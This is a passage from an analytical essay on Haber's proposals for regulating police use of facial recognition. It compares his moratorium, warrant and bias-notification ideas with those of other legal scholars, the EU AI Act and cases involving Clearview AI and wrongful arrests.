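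Haber also describes how slowly the law responded to telephone tapping. In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to tap telephones without a warrant because they had not physically entered the suspects' property. In 1934 Congress restricted the use of intercepted calls in court, but the law did not stop agents from listening and did not apply to state officials. The Court changed its position in *Katz* in 1967. In 1968, forty years after the Court's first wiretapping decision, Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which required police to get a warrant.

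## The reforms Haber proposes and the alternatives to them

Haber wants Congress to stop government agencies from using recognition technology, have a federal office study it, and only then decide whether police may use it to identify suspects. He doesn't want to leave the technology to the courts, which he expects to act too late, if at all.

### A moratorium and a federal study

Haber's plan begins with a moratorium, a temporary ban that lasts until stated conditions are met. Congress would also stop funding the technology, and courts would refuse to accept its results as evidence, even in cases that began before the ban. Haber wants the law to cover voices and gestures as well as faces, since a law about faces alone could soon be out of date. He is less clear about which government uses the ban would cover. One passage applies it to any government use, which would include passport checks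 at airports, while another applies it only to tasks related to crime.

Keeping matches out of court might achieve less than it seems. Perritt, who opposes bans, points out that prosecutors very rarely show a jury a computer match. They may rely on a witness who picked out the candidate's photograph, and Haber doesn't say whether courts should exclude such identifications too. For example, his rule would not have kept out the security guard's identification of Christopher Gatlin, although a judge might have rejected it because the detective coached the guard.

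During the moratorium, a single federal office would study the technology. Haber dismisses city and state laws as "merely bandages" and wants the same standards for police everywhere. Congress could make an exception for identifying suspects only if the study proved that the benefits outweighed the harms. Haber doesn't say how to weigh a solved robbery against a wrongful arrest. The ban would make the study harder, because the office couldn't observe police using the technology in new investigations. It could still review old case files and test software on pictures of known people.

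The benefits can be hard to measure, as one murder investigation shows. Hu (2025), in *Facial Recognition AI*, describes the search for the gunman who killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. The city's network of up to 18,000 cameras helped police trace the gunman's movements, but facial recognition did not identify him. Police released a picture from a hostel camera, taken when the suspect had lowered his mask, and a customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognised him. The case was a hard test of the software because the suspect had covered his face most of the time. A fair study would have to separate the contribution of the cameras from that of the software.

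### Haber's rules for identifying suspects

If the technology passed the study, Haber would allow police to use it under federal rules. Nobody could use software unless its training data and comparison database were diverse and its error rates were low and equal across groups. Independent researchers would test products before police used them. NIST, which already tests such software, could set standards that every supplier had to meet.

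The diversity rule is harder to apply to a comparison database than to training data. Mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid police to search these databases. Police could correct the imbalance by adding everyone's licence photo, but that would expose many more innocent people to false matches. Haber doesn't choose between these outcomes, though he recognises a similar conflict over training data, where he wants more varied faces but only from people who have given informed consent.

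Haber would require a police department to publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting a system, an idea he takes from the law professor Andrew Selbst. In it, the department would predict how well the system would work and how unequally it would affect people, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Selbst proposed the statement in an article about data-driven policing, so it would suit a forecasting program too. Haber expects less from publishing the algorithm itself, which may be a trade secret or too complicated to reveal discrimination. He thinks disclosing its input data and results may be more useful.

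Under Haber's proposal, police would need a warrant for every search, and companies could not help them without a court order. Officers who broke the rules would face sanctions. Police would also have to disclose each search to courts and to the people they had searched for, including who else was on the list of candidates. Haber doesn't say when they should disclose it. If they told a suspect before arresting him, he could flee, but if they told only the people they charged, a candidate they investigated and dropped might never find out.

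### Live tracking and its exceptions

Haber would ban live tracking permanently, and writes that no democratic state should ever permit it. But he finds it implausible that the United States would refuse to scan for terrorists during an attack, and he wants Congress to write rules for such cases, so his absolute ban would probably have at least one exception. He also discusses a "special" warrant that a court could issue for missing people. This would be easiest for a missing child whose carer agreed.

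The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with live recognition in a similar way. As Hu explains, it generally prohibits police from using live recognition in public places, with limited exceptions. The exceptions in Article 5 include searches for missing people, threats of terrorist attack and searches for suspects in certain serious crimes. For other biometric identification in criminal investigations, the Act requires testing, transparency and human oversight. Haber would make governments stop using the technology until someone has proved its benefits, which the Act doesn't require.

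The Act also restricts predictive policing, which Haber's plan doesn't cover. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling that person. They may still forecast where burglaries will happen, as Santa Cruz police did.

### The bias notification duty

Haber's 2021 plan relies on outside tests to find bias. In *Bias Notification Duty* (2024), Haber and Stern turn to bias that companies find themselves. They imagine a programmer who searches for "pilot" on an image search engine she has built and gets mostly pictures of men. She worries that this will teach people that flying is a man's job, so she changes the code to show women and people of different races as well. Users now see a fairer set of pictures, but only the programmer knows there was an imbalance. The cause may be that airlines prefer to hire men, or that many pilots come from the armed forces,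 where men are more likely to serve, but nobody will investigate because she has removed the evidence.

The proposed duty would require a company that discovered such a bias to report it to a public body similar to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The body would check whether the bias was real and study its causes and effects. It would then notify the people affected, other companies that might have the same problem, researchers and the public. It would also tell the company how and when to fix the software, and consider how to deal with the same bias in decisions people make without algorithms.

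Haber and Stern expect technology companies to object, and they list the incentives to share sensitive data among the problems they have yet to solve. They want companies to be able to report bias without fear of liability. This protection would encourage reports, but it could hurt a wrongly arrested person who wanted to sue the software's maker. A company could also avoid the duty to report by never looking for bias. The compulsory tests in Haber's earlier plan would make that harder.

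The duty would fall on "companies and their employees", so it would apply to Clearview AI or the maker of a forecasting program but, as worded, not to a police department. For example, a supplier would have to report that its software confused Black faces more often than others, but the police would not have to report that they used it mostly to search for Black people.

The pilot example is closer to predictive policing than to facial recognition. If facial recognition software confuses two Black men, the result is wrong. If a predictive policing program sends most patrols to a Black neighbourhood, the reason may be more crime there or biased records, and a company that quietly spread the patrols more evenly would make it harder to find out which. With facial recognition, waiting for the public body's instructions would be dangerous if police kept using the faulty software in the meantime,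 but Haber's rule on equal error rates would stop them from using it.

### A lasting ban, a warrant or freer use

Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, want to ban facial recognition altogether, including by private companies. In the title of a 2018 essay they called it "the perfect tool for oppression". They want to protect what they call practical obscurity. Everyone can see a woman walking through a crowd, but finding out who she is normally takes more trouble than anyone will go to. Facial recognition removes this obscurity by making her easy to identify.

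In *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, Ferguson would ban general scanning of crowds, and would prefer to ban police from searching street-camera footage, live or stored, for a particular person. He would let police compare a probe photo with stored photographs such as mugshots, but only for serious felonies and with a warrant based on probable cause.

If legislators refused to ban the tracking of particular people, Ferguson would require what he calls "probable cause-plus". Police would have to swear that no other method would work, that they had taken care not to collect images of other people's faces unnecessarily, and that they had recorded what they did. They could use tracking only for the most serious violent crimes. Haber mentions this standard when he discusses warrants for identifying suspects, but Ferguson designed it as a fallback for tracking.

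Perritt would give police more freedom. His draft law would let them search a database without a warrant if they have a face from surveillance video at a crime scene, or a sketch based on a witness's description. They would need a judge's permission to scan a crowd, and would have to show that traditional methods had failed and that the person they wanted was probably there. They would then have to destroy any matches with other people. Defendants could find out whether the software had contributed to their arrest.

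The draft doesn't require the face in the crime-scene video to be the suspect's. Read literally, it would allow police to identify every marcher the camera had recorded if someone broke a shop window during a march.

Perritt and Haber also disagree about what should happen while the evidence is uncertain. Perritt would accept a law against face matching only if studies showed that identification errors were more likely with the software than without it. Haber would keep the technology banned until studies showed that it did more good than harm. Nobody has yet made a reliable comparison, so police could keep using face matching under Perritt's approach but would have to stop under Haber's.

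Haber's plan also depends on keeping identification separate from surveillance, which is difficult with stored video. Suppose an officer searches a month of recordings from every street camera for one face. Nobody is tracking the person live, but the officer can learn where that person lives, works and worships. Ferguson would prefer to ban this. Haber would ban anything that amounts to surveillance, but he doesn't say whether this kind of search counts.

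### What a warrant would prevent

Haber would require a warrant for every search but leaves open what police must show to get one. He suggests that judges could check how often police had already searched for a particular person. That would work if police knew whom they were looking for, but they usually run a search to identify someone they don't know.

Ferguson deals with this by requiring probable cause that a crime has happened and that the face is in the database. He thinks police could show this fairly easily in many serious cases. The second part may be harder to show than he suggests, since an unknown robber may never have been arrested. It would be easier to show that the robber probably had a driving licence. The rule could therefore encourage police to search licence photos instead of mugshots.

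A warrant would protect peaceful protesters better than it would protect people from false matches. A judge should refuse to let police identify a marcher if there is no sign that she committed a crime. But a video of a robbery is good evidence of a crime, and the judge would have to approve the search before anyone knew whose face the software would return.

Ferguson's limit to serious felonies would probably have prevented more of the known mistakes. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of shoplifting and accused Michael Oliver of breaking a phone, and neither case would likely qualify. The limit would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested on suspicion of carjacking. She needed a rule about how much evidence police must have to arrest someone after a match.

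A warrant requirement would also create a written record, which Ferguson considers a major advantage, and would stop police from automatically running every face their body cameras record through a database. Supporters of a ban reply that police may misuse a system once they have it, and that legislators can later relax the rules. Ferguson prefers a ban on tracking for these reasons, but he trusts warrants for searches of stored photographs.

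### Whether adoption is inevitable

Haber thinks police use of recognition technology is close to inevitable, given how readily police have adopted earlier inventions. He also thinks governments can hardly stop a technology once people are using it. That difficulty is a good reason for Congress to hurry, but it makes his proposed moratorium look doubtful, because American police had been using facial recognition for about twenty years when he wrote. If Congress could make them stop, it could also make the ban permanent, as Selinger and Hartzog want. Haber's own proposal to ban live tracking permanently assumes that a law can hold back a useful technology.

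Detroit's police searches fell steeply after the city's legal settlement, but the police kept the software. The fall suggests that adoption is easier to reverse than Haber thought.

Haber hoped that companies would slow the use of facial recognition until Congress acted. In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year, and Microsoft followed the next day. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. Haber welcomed these decisions but noted that many other companies sold the technology.

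Vermont said in its 2020 lawsuit that Clearview AI's database held three billion photographs. In 2025, Hu reported that it held more than fifty billion and that about 3,000 police agencies used it. Emails from the New York police showed that officers had run over 5,100 searches with Clearview. Some used it on their own phones, outside the specialist unit and against department policy. Haber feared that this sort of unofficial use would be hard to prove.

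Lawsuits have restricted Clearview without closing it. Under a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview may not give most private businesses in the United States access to its face database. In 2025, a court approved another settlement that gave a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, to people whose pictures Clearview had collected. They will therefore gain if the company becomes more valuable.

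Haber expected heavy fines under European data protection law to discourage companies from copying photographs. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines did not stop Clearview from operating, at least in the United States.

Congress has done less than Haber asked for. Members proposed an indefinite national ban on police use of facial recognition in June 2020, but when Hu wrote in 2025, still no federal law regulated the technology. Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Virginia and Washington have forbidden police to arrest someone on the "sole basis" of a match.

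A second identification can easily satisfy such a law. According to Perritt, a security contractor for the shop picked Robert Williams from six photographs before his arrest, so the police had more than the match. A stronger law would require evidence that didn't depend on his looking like the thief, such as proof that he had been near the shop.

### How other scholars have used Haber's work

Hu cites *Racial Recognition* in a footnote about constitutional rights, repeating a reference from her 2022 article *Biometrics and an AI Bill of Rights*. She is citing Haber's note on a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that forecasts reoffending. The note is unrelated to his three stages. Hu neither adopts nor disputes the moratorium. She agrees that existing American law is too weak, but looks to the European Union for ideas on regulating the technology.

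Ferguson and Perritt both wrote before Haber, so neither was replying to him. Ferguson's article appeared earlier in 2021, and Perritt's is in a journal volume dated 2020. Haber cites Ferguson for the independent tests and for an annual public report on how police use the technology and on whom.
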